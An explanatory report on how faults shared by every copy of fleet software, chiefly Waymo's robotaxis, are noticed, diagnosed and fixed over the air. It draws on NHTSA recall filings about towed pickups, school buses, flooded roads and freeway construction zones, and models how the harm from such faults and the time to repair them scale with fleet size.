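# Repairing unforeseen failures in fleets of identical AI systems

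## Identical fleets, shared faults and over-the-air updates

A fleet of identical AI systems is a group of vehicles or other machines that run the same software under one developer's control. Robotaxis, or driverless taxis, have the fullest public record because US law requires their makers to report safety defects. Language models that answer millions of people from one set of trained weights are another example. When the developer fails to foresee a problem, every copy has the same gap until someone notices it, finds its cause, tests a correction and installs it everywhere.

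### Two collisions with one pickup truck

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was improperly driving straight ahead in the shared turn lane in the middle of the road, and the pickup jutted into the traffic lane on its right. A driverless car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, approached from behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup, which was still across more than one lane. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and caused no injuries, according to Waymo's account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Waymo's public announcement, *Voluntary recall of our previous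 software* (2024), adds that neither car was carrying riders.

Waymo traced the collisions to its software, which had incorrectly predicted the pickup's path. A towed vehicle normally follows directly behind the one pulling it. This pickup was facing backwards, so the wheels that steer were at the rear, and they had turned to one side. That kept the pickup at an angle to the tow truck, which Waymo calls a "persistent orientation mismatch".

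Waymo told the Phoenix police and the Arizona Department of Public Safety on the same day, and NHTSA on 15 December. It began to install corrected software on 20 December, nine days after the collisions, and finished on 12 January 2024. Waymo's Safety Board decided on 7 February that the matter warranted a formal recall report. NHTSA (2024), in its letter of acknowledgement, dates that report to 13 February, a month after the last car was updated.

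The two Waymo cars ran the same software and met nearly the same scene, so the second had little better chance of avoiding the pickup than the first. The error was present in all 444 of the driving systems that the recall covers. Two human drivers might have hit the pickup too, but each would have made their own mistake, out of tiredness, haste or a poor guess about the angle, and a third might well have steered round it. Shared software also has an advantage, because Waymo could remove the error from its whole fleet in just over a month, while a human driver who learns from a collision improves only their own driving.

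### Faults, triggers and releases

The Phoenix error was a shared fault, a defect in every copy because every copy runs the same software. Until 11 December 2023 it was also a latent fault, present but not yet exposed by its trigger, which was a pickup on tow with its trailing wheels turned. Waymo called such encounters exceptionally rare, and its figures are consistent with that. By February 2024 its cars had covered more than 10 million miles with no driver, and its report lists two collisions from this fault, both with the same truck. The oldest recalled systems date from March 2022, so the fault may have gone unnoticed for as long as 21 months.

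A release is a numbered or dated version of the software that the developer installs across the fleet. Release dates mark when a fault began and ended. The fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which concerns stopped school buses, began with Waymo's release of 20 August 2025 and ended with its release of 5 November. Sometimes the correction also includes a map update. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) covers vehicles that lacked either a software release of 29 May 2024 or a map update of 4 June.

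New releases usually arrive wirelessly as over-the-air updates, without a workshop visit. Waymo owns all its cars and knows which software each one is running, so it has no customers who put off updates, as InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* pointed out. Privately owned cars are less uniform. Tesla sells its driver assistance as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which still needs an attentive human at the wheel. The software reached owners in at least three successive builds around September 2026, according to Teslarati's *Watch Tesla's "guardian angel" FSD feature take over for collision evasion* (2026). Cars with Tesla's older computer received a reduced version without the new collision-evasion feature, so only the newer cars would share a fault in that feature.

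### How the software drives

An automated driving system consists of the sensors, computers and software that drive a vehicle without a human driver. Engineers commonly divide the software's work into perception, prediction and planning. Perception uses data from cameras, radar and laser sensors to work out what is around the car and where, such as trucks, cyclists and cones. Prediction estimates where each of those things will be over the next few seconds. Planning then picks a path and a speed for the car. The system repeats this cycle many times a second.

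An error early in this chain carries through to the end. In Phoenix, the planning software could have worked as designed and still sent the car into the pickup, because it was planning around a movement that never happened. It is also not always clear which part has failed. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), about cars that drove into freeway construction zones, Waymo blamed wrong priorities among hazards (a planning fault), a failure to recognise the construction zone (a perception fault), or both.

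Much of this software is learned from data. Engineers train neural networks on large numbers of recorded traffic scenes, adjusting the networks' internal values until the outputs match the recordings. The learned parts generalise from these examples rather than following a rule that an engineer wrote for how a towed pickup moves. They work well in scenes that resemble the training data and less dependably in others. Recordings would seldom contain a pickup on a badly skewed tow. That this explains the Phoenix collisions is only a guess, because Waymo's report lists the cause as "NR", not reported.

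### What a software recall is

In US law, a recall is the formal correction of a safety defect, and a software update can be the entire remedy, with no visit to a workshop. The procedure starts when the manufacturer or the head of NHTSA decides that a defect exists and that it bears on safety. Under Part 573 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2015), the manufacturer then has five working days to send NHTSA a report. The first version must name the manufacturer, identify the vehicles or equipment, and describe the defect. The manufacturer may add other details as it confirms them, including the number of items that may be involved, the percentage that actually contain the defect, a chronology of the events behind the decision, and the plan for the remedy.

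The five days run from the decision, not from the first incident. Waymo filed its report on the towed pickup four working days after its Safety Board's decision, but that decision came 58 days after the collisions. The delay caused no harm on the road because Waymo had already replaced the software. Elsewhere, arguments over whether a defect exists have delayed the remedy itself. Gilboy (2024), in *Waymo AVs Recalled After Hitting Same Truck Two Separate Times Within Minutes*, contrasted Waymo with Tesla, which issued a recall update for its Autopilot driver assistance only after fighting NHTSA for years over how the system monitored drivers.

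After filing the report, the manufacturer must notify owners under Part 577 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), a step that was unnecessary in the Phoenix case because Waymo was the only owner. NHTSA reminded Waymo in a letter about a 2025 recall that a manufacturer may not sell a vehicle with a notified defect until it has repaired it, and must file eight quarterly progress reports followed by three annual reports. If the recall begins before a remedy exists, the manufacturer must also amend its report once it has one, as NHTSA stated in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

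The date of a recall is therefore a poor guide to the date of the repair. Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November 2026. It had completed the update for one on 6 November and was still working on a remedy for the other, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

The percentage in a Part 573 recall report is the manufacturer's estimate of how many of the listed items contain the defect. It doesn't measure how often the defect causes a failure. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) gives an estimate of 100% for 3,791 Waymo systems that might drive into floodwater. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) attributed the estimate to regulators and called it a "100% defect rate", which sounds as though every car would fail.

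For mechanical defects, the share of recalled vehicles that have the fault is often well below 100%. El Balad's Arabic-language report *تسلا في ورطة جديدة.. استدعاء موديل Y بسبب خطر انفصال التعليق* describes one such Tesla recall. Someone at the factory had switched off an automatic inspection device by mistake between 26 July and 4 August 2026, and some cars left the line with loose suspension bolts. The other cars were sound, and only a mechanic checking the bolts with a wrench could tell which cars were faulty. A fault in shared software, however, is present in every copy of the same release. All the Waymo reports in the table below that date from before November 2026 give 100%.

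### How large the fleets are

Because each of these recalls covers all or nearly all of Waymo's driverless cars, the reports also give a rough count of the fleet. That count can be out of date by the time a report is filed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), filed in May 2025, covers cars with software from before 7 November 2024, so it describes the fleet as it was half a year earlier. The latest figure is in Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, which found that each of the November 2026 recalls appears to cover the entire fleet.

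| Source | Filed | Systems covered | Which systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, 24E-013 | February 2024 | 444 | Software before the release of 20 December 2023 |
| NHTSA, 24E-049 | June 2024 | 672 | Software before 29 May 2024, map before 4 June 2024 |
| NHTSA, 25E-034 | May 2025 | 1,212 | Software before the release of 7 November 2024 |
| NHTSA, 25E084 | December 2025 | 3,067 | Software from 20 August 2025 until the release of 5 November 2025 |
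| NHTSA, 26E026 | May 2026 | 3,791 | Fifth and sixth generation, before changes of 20 April 2026 |
| NHTSA, 26E035 | June 2026 | 3,871 | Fifth generation only |
| Rivers | November 2026 | 4,488 | Fifth and sixth generation |

The number of Waymo cars that one fault can affect has thus grown about tenfold in three years. The company wants 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*) and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). The 2026 goal looks ambitious, since Waymo would have to add some 3,500 cars to its November count in about six weeks.

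Other operators are smaller or harder to count. Tesla Mag's *Robotaxi au Texas* (2026) found 1,302 Tesla robotaxis and 1,297 Waymo vehicles in the Texas state registry on 11 November 2026, though registered vehicles may not be in service. Uber aims for 2,000 robotaxis worldwide by the end of 2027 and eventually 120,000, according to InsideEVs' *Uber Wants Thousands Of Robotaxis By 2027. Waymo Is Already There* (2026). Uber relies on partnerships with several robotaxi companies, so its cars would form multiple fleets in the sense used here, each with its own software and faults.

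Consumer fleets are far bigger than robotaxi fleets. In August 2026 Tesla recalled nearly 3 million vehicles over doors that may be hard to open after a crash (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Tesla recalls nearly 3M vehicles over doors*). The defect was unrelated to driver assistance, and not every owner pays for the more advanced driver-assistance features, but the number indicates how many cars one company can have on the road. Tesla carried out another recent recall, of about 2.26 million cars, entirely over the air, according to El Balad. The 20,000 robotaxis that Waymo plans would be less than one per cent of either total.

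### The steps of a repair

Repair time is the time from the first known failure until every copy has a fix. For the towed pickup it was 32 days, and installation took 23 of them. The repair work has seven steps.

1. Notice: someone recognises that an event on the road points to a fault in the software.
2. Restrict: the developer limits where, when or how the fleet may drive until a fix is ready, as Waymo did on the day in April 2026 when one of its cars met a flooded road.
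3. Diagnose: engineers work out which part of the system failed, and in what circumstances it would fail again.
4. Change: they alter the software, the training data or the map so that the trigger no longer causes the failure.
5. Test: they check that the change works and that it has not damaged behaviour that used to be correct.
6. Release: the developer installs the new version on every vehicle, usually over the air.
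7. Check: the developer watches the updated fleet to see whether the failure comes back, as NHTSA suspects happened after Waymo's school-bus update.

None of these steps can begin before the first failure, and the second Phoenix collision came only minutes after the first. The rest of the fleet stays exposed until the steps are finished, and a bigger fleet will meet a given trigger more often in the same time. Crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles County tripled in 2025, according to federal crash data reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026), although the company has reported fewer crashes per million miles every year since 2023. A lower crash rate does not by itself make repairs faster. It is unclear whether the seven steps can be quick enough for fleets of tens of thousands or millions. If they cannot,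 one possible substitute for foresight is a system that copes safely with situations nobody predicted, for instance by stopping. Another is a fleet whose copies differ enough that a single trigger does not defeat them all.

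## How the harm from one shared fault grows with the fleet

Running the same software in every vehicle makes the number of faulty vehicles vary more widely around its average, but does not in itself raise that average. Suppose that each of N vehicles has a probability p of carrying a particular fault. If a separate team had developed the software for each vehicle, the faults would occur independently, and the expected number of faulty vehicles would be Np. If all N vehicles run one release, either every vehicle has the fault, with probability p, or none does, and the expected number is still Np.

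The variance, which measures how widely the number of faulty vehicles scatters around its average, is N times larger in an identical fleet than in a fleet of N separately developed vehicles. For a single vehicle, it is p(1−p). Variances of independent quantities add up, so N separately developed vehicles have a variance of Np(1−p). In an identical fleet, all the vehicles are faulty or none are, so the number of faulty vehicles is N times one yes-or-no outcome. Multiplying a quantity by N multiplies its variance by N², which gives N²p(1−p). The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is √N times larger in the identical fleet.

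Waymo's November 2026 recalls covered 4,488 vehicles. If p is 1%, a value assumed for illustration, a fleet of that size would have about 45 faulty vehicles on average, whether the faults are independent or shared. With independent faults, the standard deviation is just under 7, so the operator would almost always have between 25 and 65 faulty vehicles. With identical software, the standard deviation is 447, because there is a 99% chance that no vehicle has the fault and a 1% chance that all 4,488 do.

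Real fleets can fall between these two extremes, for example when cars share some components but not others. If ρ is the correlation between the faults of any two cars (0 for independent faults, 1 for identical software), the variance is Np(1−p)[1 + (N−1)ρ]. A correlation of 0.1 would raise the standard deviation in this example from 7 to 141.

An operator can take 45 faulty cars off the road and run the others, but if the whole fleet has the fault, it must either keep running faulty cars or suspend the service. Harm can also grow faster than the number of vehicles that fail together. One stalled robotaxi delays the cars behind it, but many stalled at once, as in a San Francisco power cut, can obstruct traffic across a city.

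### One diagnosis for every copy

The same concentration means that repair takes much less work. With separately developed software, each of the 45 faulty vehicles would need its own diagnosis, correction and tests. An identical fleet needs at most one diagnosis for this fault, and 99 times in 100 it needs none.

A shared fault is also easier to detect, because any car in the fleet can reveal it. A fault that appears once in 1.2 million miles, roughly the rate of the school-bus fault discussed below, would take about 35 years to appear in a single robotaxi driving 93 miles a day. If only that car had the fault, its owner would probably scrap the car before anyone noticed. In a fleet of 3,067 such cars, the fault would appear about every four days, often enough for engineers to see a pattern.

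The two kinds of fleet would also have different values of p. N separate teams would each have a fraction of the engineers and recorded miles, so their software would probably contain more faults. Human drivers are the nearest real equivalent, since each has learned separately. Police can only fine them one by one for breaking the laws on stopping for school buses. The National Association of State Directors of Pupil Transportation Services estimates from surveys that American drivers break these laws 42 million times a year (Education Week, 2026).

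### Expected failures before repair

Let m be the number of miles that each vehicle drives in a day, and r the number of failures that the fault causes per mile. The fleet then has N·m·r failures a day on average. Suppose that the operator acts once it has seen k failures, and that T days pass between that moment and the repair of the last vehicle. The expected number of failures before repair is

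k + N·m·r·T

A larger fleet reveals a fault sooner but has more failures while the fault is being repaired. The operator waits k/(N·m·r) days on average for the k failures, so doubling the fleet halves the wait and leaves k unchanged. But it also doubles the number of failures during the T days. As N grows, the total repair time shrinks towards T while the number of failures keeps rising. An operator can therefore repair faults in fewer days every year and still expose the public to more failures from each one.

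The formula treats the whole fleet as exposed until the last day. If the operator installs the fix at a steady pace, on average half the fleet already has it during the installation period, so those days count for half. An interim restriction lowers m or r before any fix exists. Missed failures raise the total. If the operator recognises only a fraction q of failures, k/q will have happened by the time it has seen k. NHTSA allowed for this when it began to investigate Waymo's behaviour around school buses based on one media report. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already occurred, partly because the fleet was covering so many miles.

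Between 1 October and 6 November 2026, Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes at least eight times. On 6 November the company changed its software to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes, but a few days later three more cars drove into lanes closed off with cones, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). If the software change counts as Waymo's response, k was at least eight and three more failures followed. The dates are uncertain, however, because *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) puts an incident with three cars on 5 November. If both accounts describe the same event, those three failures came before the change.

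The product N·m·r also explains how Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County could triple in 2025 while its crash rate per mile fell. The cars' mileage there must have grown faster than the rate fell.

### The school-bus fault of 2025

In autumn 2025, Waymo cars that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights sometimes drove on too early because the software classified them as being in the bus's way. In its recall report to NHTSA, Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to this fault, the first on 25 September and the last on 14 November. NHTSA put the mileage of Waymo's automated driving system at about two million miles a week. At that rate, the system drove 14.3 million miles in those 50 days, with one citation per 1.2 million miles.

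One person driving about 13,000 miles a year would need roughly 90 years to drive that far. Waymo equates 171 million miles with 200 lifetimes of driving, or 855,000 miles each, according to Claire Yubin Oh of Sherwood News. By that measure, the fault would produce one citation in about 1.4 lifetimes. A hundred test cars, each driving as much as a Waymo robotaxi, would produce one in about four months.

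The 3,067 Waymo vehicles covered by the recall had 12 citations in 50 days, or 0.24 a day. A fleet of a million vehicles, used as heavily, would be 326 times as large and have about 78 a day. The mileage cancels out of this estimate, so an error in NHTSA's figure of two million miles would not affect it.

The table applies the same rate to four fleet sizes. The assumed 93 miles per vehicle per day is two million miles a week divided among 3,067 vehicles. T is 18 days, the time from Waymo's decision to release a hotfix (a correction outside the normal release schedule) until the last car had it.

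| Vehicles | Failures per day | Average wait for one failure | Failures in 18 days | Time to reach 12 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,067 (school-bus recall, 2025) | 0.24 | 4.2 days | 4 | 50 days |
| 4,488 (recalls of November 2026) | 0.35 | 2.8 days | 6 | 34 days |
| 20,000 (Waymo's goal for the end of 2027) | 1.6 | 15 hours | 28 | 8 days |
| 1,000,000 | 78 | 18 minutes | 1,400 | 3.7 hours |

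The last column can be used to set a limit on T. If the operator of a million vehicles wants to keep failures during the repair to 12 or fewer, the number of citations in 2025, it has about four hours to diagnose the fault, change the software, test the change and install it on every vehicle. Waymo took 12 days for the installation alone.

None of the 2025 failures led to a collision, but the Austin school district's letter *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) describes a Waymo car that drove past a stopped bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. Twelve failures without a collision are statistically compatible with a collision risk as high as one in five per failure. The true risk is probably far lower, because the cars' sensors and pedestrian-avoidance software were still working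 as they passed the buses. But in a fleet of a million vehicles, even a risk of one in a thousand per failure would mean one or two collisions during an 18-day repair.

### How firm the four-hour figure is

This estimate is rough because it is based on only twelve citations. If the citations came at random, the long-run average for such a period could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 21, which would put the limit on T between two and seven hours. The size of the 2025 fleet is also uncertain. When NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2025, it estimated that Waymo had 2,000 vehicles with this system. With that number instead of 3,067, a million vehicles would have 120 failures a day, and the limit would fall to 2.4 hours.

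Citations undercount failures. The first event that Waymo later traced to the fault, on 22 September, drew no citation, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring. Waymo also began installing the hotfix on 5 November, so part of the fleet no longer had the fault in the last nine days of the period. If the installation went at a steady pace, accounting for the repaired vehicles raises the rate by only about 7%.

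Differences in how closely buses were monitored probably matter much more. School Transportation News, a trade magazine, reports that the Austin district had cameras installed on all 519 of its buses in 2024, and that citations for illegal passing began soon afterwards. By 20 November 2025 the district had recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. The 12 citations from the entire fleet average 1.7 a week. Austin was one of several cities where Waymo operated, so either the fault was unusually common there or many failures elsewhere went unrecorded. In the second case, r could be several times higher and the limit on T correspondingly shorter.

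But some of the Austin violations may have had another cause. On 12 January 2026, after the update, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin and asked a remote assistance worker whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered no, and the car drove on. Five other vehicles passed the bus while it was stopped, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). One worker's wrong answer is not a shared software fault, though a traffic camera would record the same violation either way.

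A better count may exist, but NHTSA has not published it. The agency opened a new inquiry in November 2026. It marked the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post about the filing, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Most of the incidents happened after the update, as Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* also reports. If the same fault caused them, the repair did not end in November 2025, and T was much longer than 18 days. Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

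Exposure to school buses also varies, so the four-hour limit is only an average. The buses run on weekdays, mostly in the morning and afternoon. The Austin district asked Waymo to stop driving between 5:20 and 9:30 a.m. and between 3 and 7 p.m., just over eight hours a day. If all 78 daily failures (546 a week) fell within those hours on five school days, a million vehicles would have about 13 an hour, and 12 failures would take less than an hour. But a fault discovered on a Friday evening would leave the operator a whole weekend without school buses.

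Vehicles also drive different distances, so total mileage is a better guide to exposure than the number of vehicles. FutureSearch, a forecasting service, puts Waymo's driverless mileage at 6 million miles a week by 24 November 2026, up from 3.9 million in the second quarter, while the fleet grew by only 16%. Its figures are second-hand, though Waymo has reported more than 4 million miles a week. At 6 million, each of the 4,488 vehicles averages about 190 miles a day, twice the figure in the table, and the limit for a million such vehicles falls below two hours. If a million private cars each drove 13,000 miles a year, they would have fewer than half as many failures as the table shows, even if the software did all the driving, and the limit would be nearly ten hours.

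Finally, failures can come in clusters. Three Waymo cars drove into the same closed construction zone near Burlingame, California, and two hit the same pickup in Phoenix. Clustering does not change the expected number of failures, but it makes them less informative, because engineers learn little more about the trigger from three cars in one construction zone than from one. If an operator needs to see several different scenes before it recognises a pattern, a dense fleet may have more than k failures before the operator has seen enough scenes.

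### More faults under repair at once

The formula covers a single fault, but software may contain many latent faults, some of them very rare. In a fleet that drives two million miles a week, a fault that causes one failure per 100 million miles appears about once a year. In a fleet of a million vehicles driving 93 miles a day each, it would appear almost daily. The larger fleet therefore exposes faults that could go unnoticed for years in a smaller one, and its engineers have more of them to repair at the same time. If they repair them one after another, T grows as well.

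TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* similarly argues that Waymo's expansion exposes unusual cases faster than the software can handle them. TNW also notes that construction zones are common on American freeways, which weakens its example. A system that fails at them was not ready for freeways, whatever the size of the fleet, and better testing before launch would probably have caught the fault. The school-bus fault, at one citation per 1.2 million miles, was much harder to find in advance.

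### What a repair costs

Suspended service is the most visible harm. On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo stopped offering freeway rides in all five markets that had them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It was the second such pause that year. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* noted that losing the freeways could change routes, ride lengths and how prices compare with Uber or Lyft. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reported that Waymo had also paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

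Suspending all of Waymo's service in California would cost roughly three-quarters of a million dollars a day in fares, based on public figures. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports from state data that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that Waymo's revenue was running at $355 million a year in February 2026. Waymo was providing some 450,000 rides a week at about that time, which comes to around $15 a ride. A freeway ban costs less than a full suspension, because many trips can use other roads, but Waymo hasn't said how much less.

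An operator can also refuse to suspend service. The Austin district's request would have cut Waymo's service in the city by about 41 hours a week, or 27 hours for each violation avoided at the district's rate of 1.5 a week. Waymo declined to suspend service around schools because it considered its recent fixes sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

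Fleet size does not change this trade-off much. A fleet ten times as large loses ten times as many fares during a suspension and avoids ten times as many failures. But engineering and testing do not grow in proportion to the fleet, because finding the cause of a shared fault takes roughly the same work for 3,000 vehicles as for a million. A larger operator can spread that work over more vehicles and has a strong reason to spend more to speed it up. Waymo's recall report on the school buses gives dates for the main steps of the repair but not the cost of the engineers' time, the computing or the test driving.

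Fines have been trivial by comparison. The Austin district issued Waymo its 20th citation of the school year on 1 December 2025, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*. At the $300 per ticket that Bot Mutiny mentions, the total is $6,000. Investigations take more effort. NHTSA opened its first inquiry in October 2025 and sent Waymo a formal list of questions, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), in December. NHTSA's inquiry of November 2026, a year after Waymo had installed the update, covers 2,895 vehicles.

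Regulators can also penalise the whole fleet for what a few cars have done. A human driver who enters a construction zone may lose their own licence, but the DMV's freeway ban applies to every driverless Waymo car in the state. The DMV cited two November incidents involving four cars, and similar incidents in May, to explain the ban. Because the cars share their software, evidence of a fault in a few is evidence of a fault in all of them. The DMV will keep the restriction until Waymo demonstrates that it has corrected the problem.

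Lost trust is the hardest harm to measure. The Las Vegas Review-Journal reported that only 33% of voters had a favourable impression of autonomous vehicles, but a single figure can't show whether the school-bus incidents changed anyone's mind. September 2026 was Waymo's busiest month in California, after recalls in May and June and what Hubbard calls a sluggish summer. The recalls evidently did not drive riders away for good, but Waymo had expanded its California service area in August, and new riders there could have hidden a loss elsewhere. Ridership also leaves out parents, road workers and other people who share the streets with the cars but never book one.

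## Five fleet repairs, timed from first incident to last vehicle

Recall reports contain enough dates to time a repair, although the manufacturer chooses which event its chronology starts with. Four of the five repairs are Waymo's, from September 2025 to November 2026. The fifth is Tesla's correction of its Autopilot driver assistance, which involved about two million privately owned cars. The manufacturer got a fix onto every vehicle in three of the five cases, but in two of those three, cars later failed again in much the same way.

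### School buses

The school-bus fault came from Waymo's software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. Most of the fleet received it in mid-September. The first known case, according to Waymo's report to NHTSA, was on 22 September. A Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm, the sign that swings out from its side while children get on or off.

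In October Waymo's engineers analysed why its cars were passing stopped buses more often, found the behaviour responsible and wrote a correction. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided to release it as a hotfix. Installation began on 5 November and reached the last of the 3,067 cars on 17 November. The repair took 56 days in all: 38 before the committee's decision, 6 between the decision and the first installation, and 12 for installation.

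The first 38 days were the longest stage and have the fewest recorded dates. They cover noticing the failure, diagnosing it and changing the software, and Waymo dates the engineers' part only to October. How long the tests took is also unclear. Waymo reported "successful validation" before the installation, so some testing probably fell within the 6 days, but some may have come before the committee met.

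NHTSA had been investigating since 17 October because of a car that stopped for a school bus and then drove around its front, close to students getting off. More than a month later, the agency did not seem to know that a fix existed. Tanya Topka, director of its Office of Defects Investigation, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had developed one and whether it would file a recall. She referred to the Austin school district's letter of 20 November, so every car already had the hotfix when she wrote. Waymo's Safety Board decided on the recall on 2 December, after a review that covered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

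Waymo was confident that the hotfix had worked. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, put the cars' performance around school buses at "a level better than human drivers" (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). The Austin school district disagreed, and its lawyer counted five violations after Waymo's letter of 5 November (School Transportation News, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). Those five are weak evidence against the hotfix because some cars ran the old software until 17 November.

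Later violations are harder to dismiss, but the Austin count is too small to show whether the hotfix made any difference there. School Transportation News reported that the district's total rose from 19 on 20 November to 24 by mid-January. Holidays probably took up about three of those eight weeks, which leaves one violation per school week, compared with 1.5 before. At the old rate, five school weeks would have brought seven or eight violations, and chance alone would produce five or fewer about a quarter of the time.

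Some of the incidents may have had nothing to do with this fault. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) describes six cases in Atlanta, starting in May, months before the release that Waymo blames. Waymo wrote of "increased rates" of such events, which implies that its cars had occasionally passed stopped buses before. The hotfix could have removed the additional failures, as intended, but not the older ones. It also could not have prevented the remote assistance error of 12 January 2026, which the NTSB investigated together with an incident two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route.

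On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, to assess whether the remedy was adequate. It said it did so because "a majority" of the incidents it had counted came after 17 November 2025. The agency also aimed to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports", according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. A recall query can lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but, as Bot Mutiny points out, it is not a finding that the remedy failed.

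The hotfix may have helped even though most of the incidents came after it, because the later period was much longer. Waymo's cars drove about 16 million miles between the first known event and the end of the installation. In the following year they probably drove around 150 million, if the weekly average was three million. Even excluding school holidays, the rate of failures per mile could have fallen by more than 80% with most of the incidents still coming after the hotfix. This assumes that NHTSA's count begins in September 2025. If it includes the earlier Atlanta cases, the possible improvement is smaller.

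Waymo told Reuters that there had been no citations since March 2026. That would fit a large improvement, but it also suggests that citations continued for some months after the installation. If the last of them came from the original fault, the repair took about half a year instead of 56 days.

The query covers 2,895 vehicles, 172 fewer than the recall, and NHTSA has not explained the difference. These may be the cars from the original 3,067 that were still in service a year later. They are unlikely to be Waymo's entire fifth-generation fleet, because a recall in June 2026 covered 3,871 cars of that generation, and Waymo would have had to retire nearly a thousand of them in five months to get down to 2,895.

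### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed before driving in. Salado Creek swept it away, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI (2026), citing the *San Antonio Express-News*.

Waymo restricted all 3,791 of its driverless vehicles on the same day. It told NHTSA that it had barred them from higher-speed roads at times and places with an elevated risk of flooding. It could act so quickly because it tightened its weather-related controls and changed the cars' maps, which required no new driving software. Its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later.

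The permanent fix is by far the longest stage. Waymo was still developing it when it filed the recall in May, and does not appear to have sent NHTSA the required amendment by 30 November 2026, 224 days after the car entered the creek. It may have improved the software without announcing it, but nothing in the public record confirms this. The recall covers systems dating back to March 2022, so for as long as four years the cars may have been slowing for deep water but not stopping.

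The same-day response also looks slower if timed from an earlier incident. WPXI reported that on 4 April another empty Waymo car had to be pulled from high water in San Antonio, at McCullough Avenue and Contour Drive. Waymo left this event out of its chronology. If the same fault caused it, Waymo took 16 days to restrict the fleet. Waymo may have had a legitimate reason to omit it, because the recall concerns only higher-speed roads and the earlier car may have been on a slower street, but the company's filing does not settle the question.

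The restriction also failed to keep every car off flooded streets, so Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May. Either the restriction missed some of the places and times with flooding, or these were slower streets outside its scope. WPXI also mentions footage of Waymo cars stalling on a flooded street in Austin while other drivers steered around them, but gives no date.

### Freeway construction zones

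On 11 April 2026 a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and entered a planned construction zone. Five similar events followed on 19 April. The Field Safety Committee began meeting the next day and restricted freeway driving until Waymo had introduced what it calls operational mitigations, meant to improve how the cars recognised and responded to freeway closures.

Waymo's report to NHTSA gives no end date for that restriction. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a freeway lane and entered an active construction area, so freeway driving there had either resumed by then or never stopped. On 19 May Waymo restricted freeway driving again, this time until it had found and addressed the root causes. The Safety Board considered the matter on 1 June, asked for more information, and decided on a recall a week later. Waymo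 began installing new software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and updated the last car on 29 June.

The repair took 79 days from the first event, and 57 of those days passed between the first restriction and the start of installation. For part of that time, Waymo evidently thought its operational mitigations were enough. If engineers began searching in earnest for root causes only after the Bay Area events, they took at most 28 days to find the causes, change the software and test it. Waymo let cars back onto freeways four days before installation was complete. Presumably only updated cars returned, but the report does not confirm this.

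Waymo described the remedy in detail only after installing it. In the version of its report sent to NHTSA on 17 June, Waymo promised software improvements in general terms and an update "once a remedy is deployed", although it had begun installation the day before. According to the 2 July version, the new software recognises construction zones better, gives them priority over other freeway hazards, and slows the car when it may already be inside one. Waymo also expanded what its remote assistance staff can do for a car in a construction zone.

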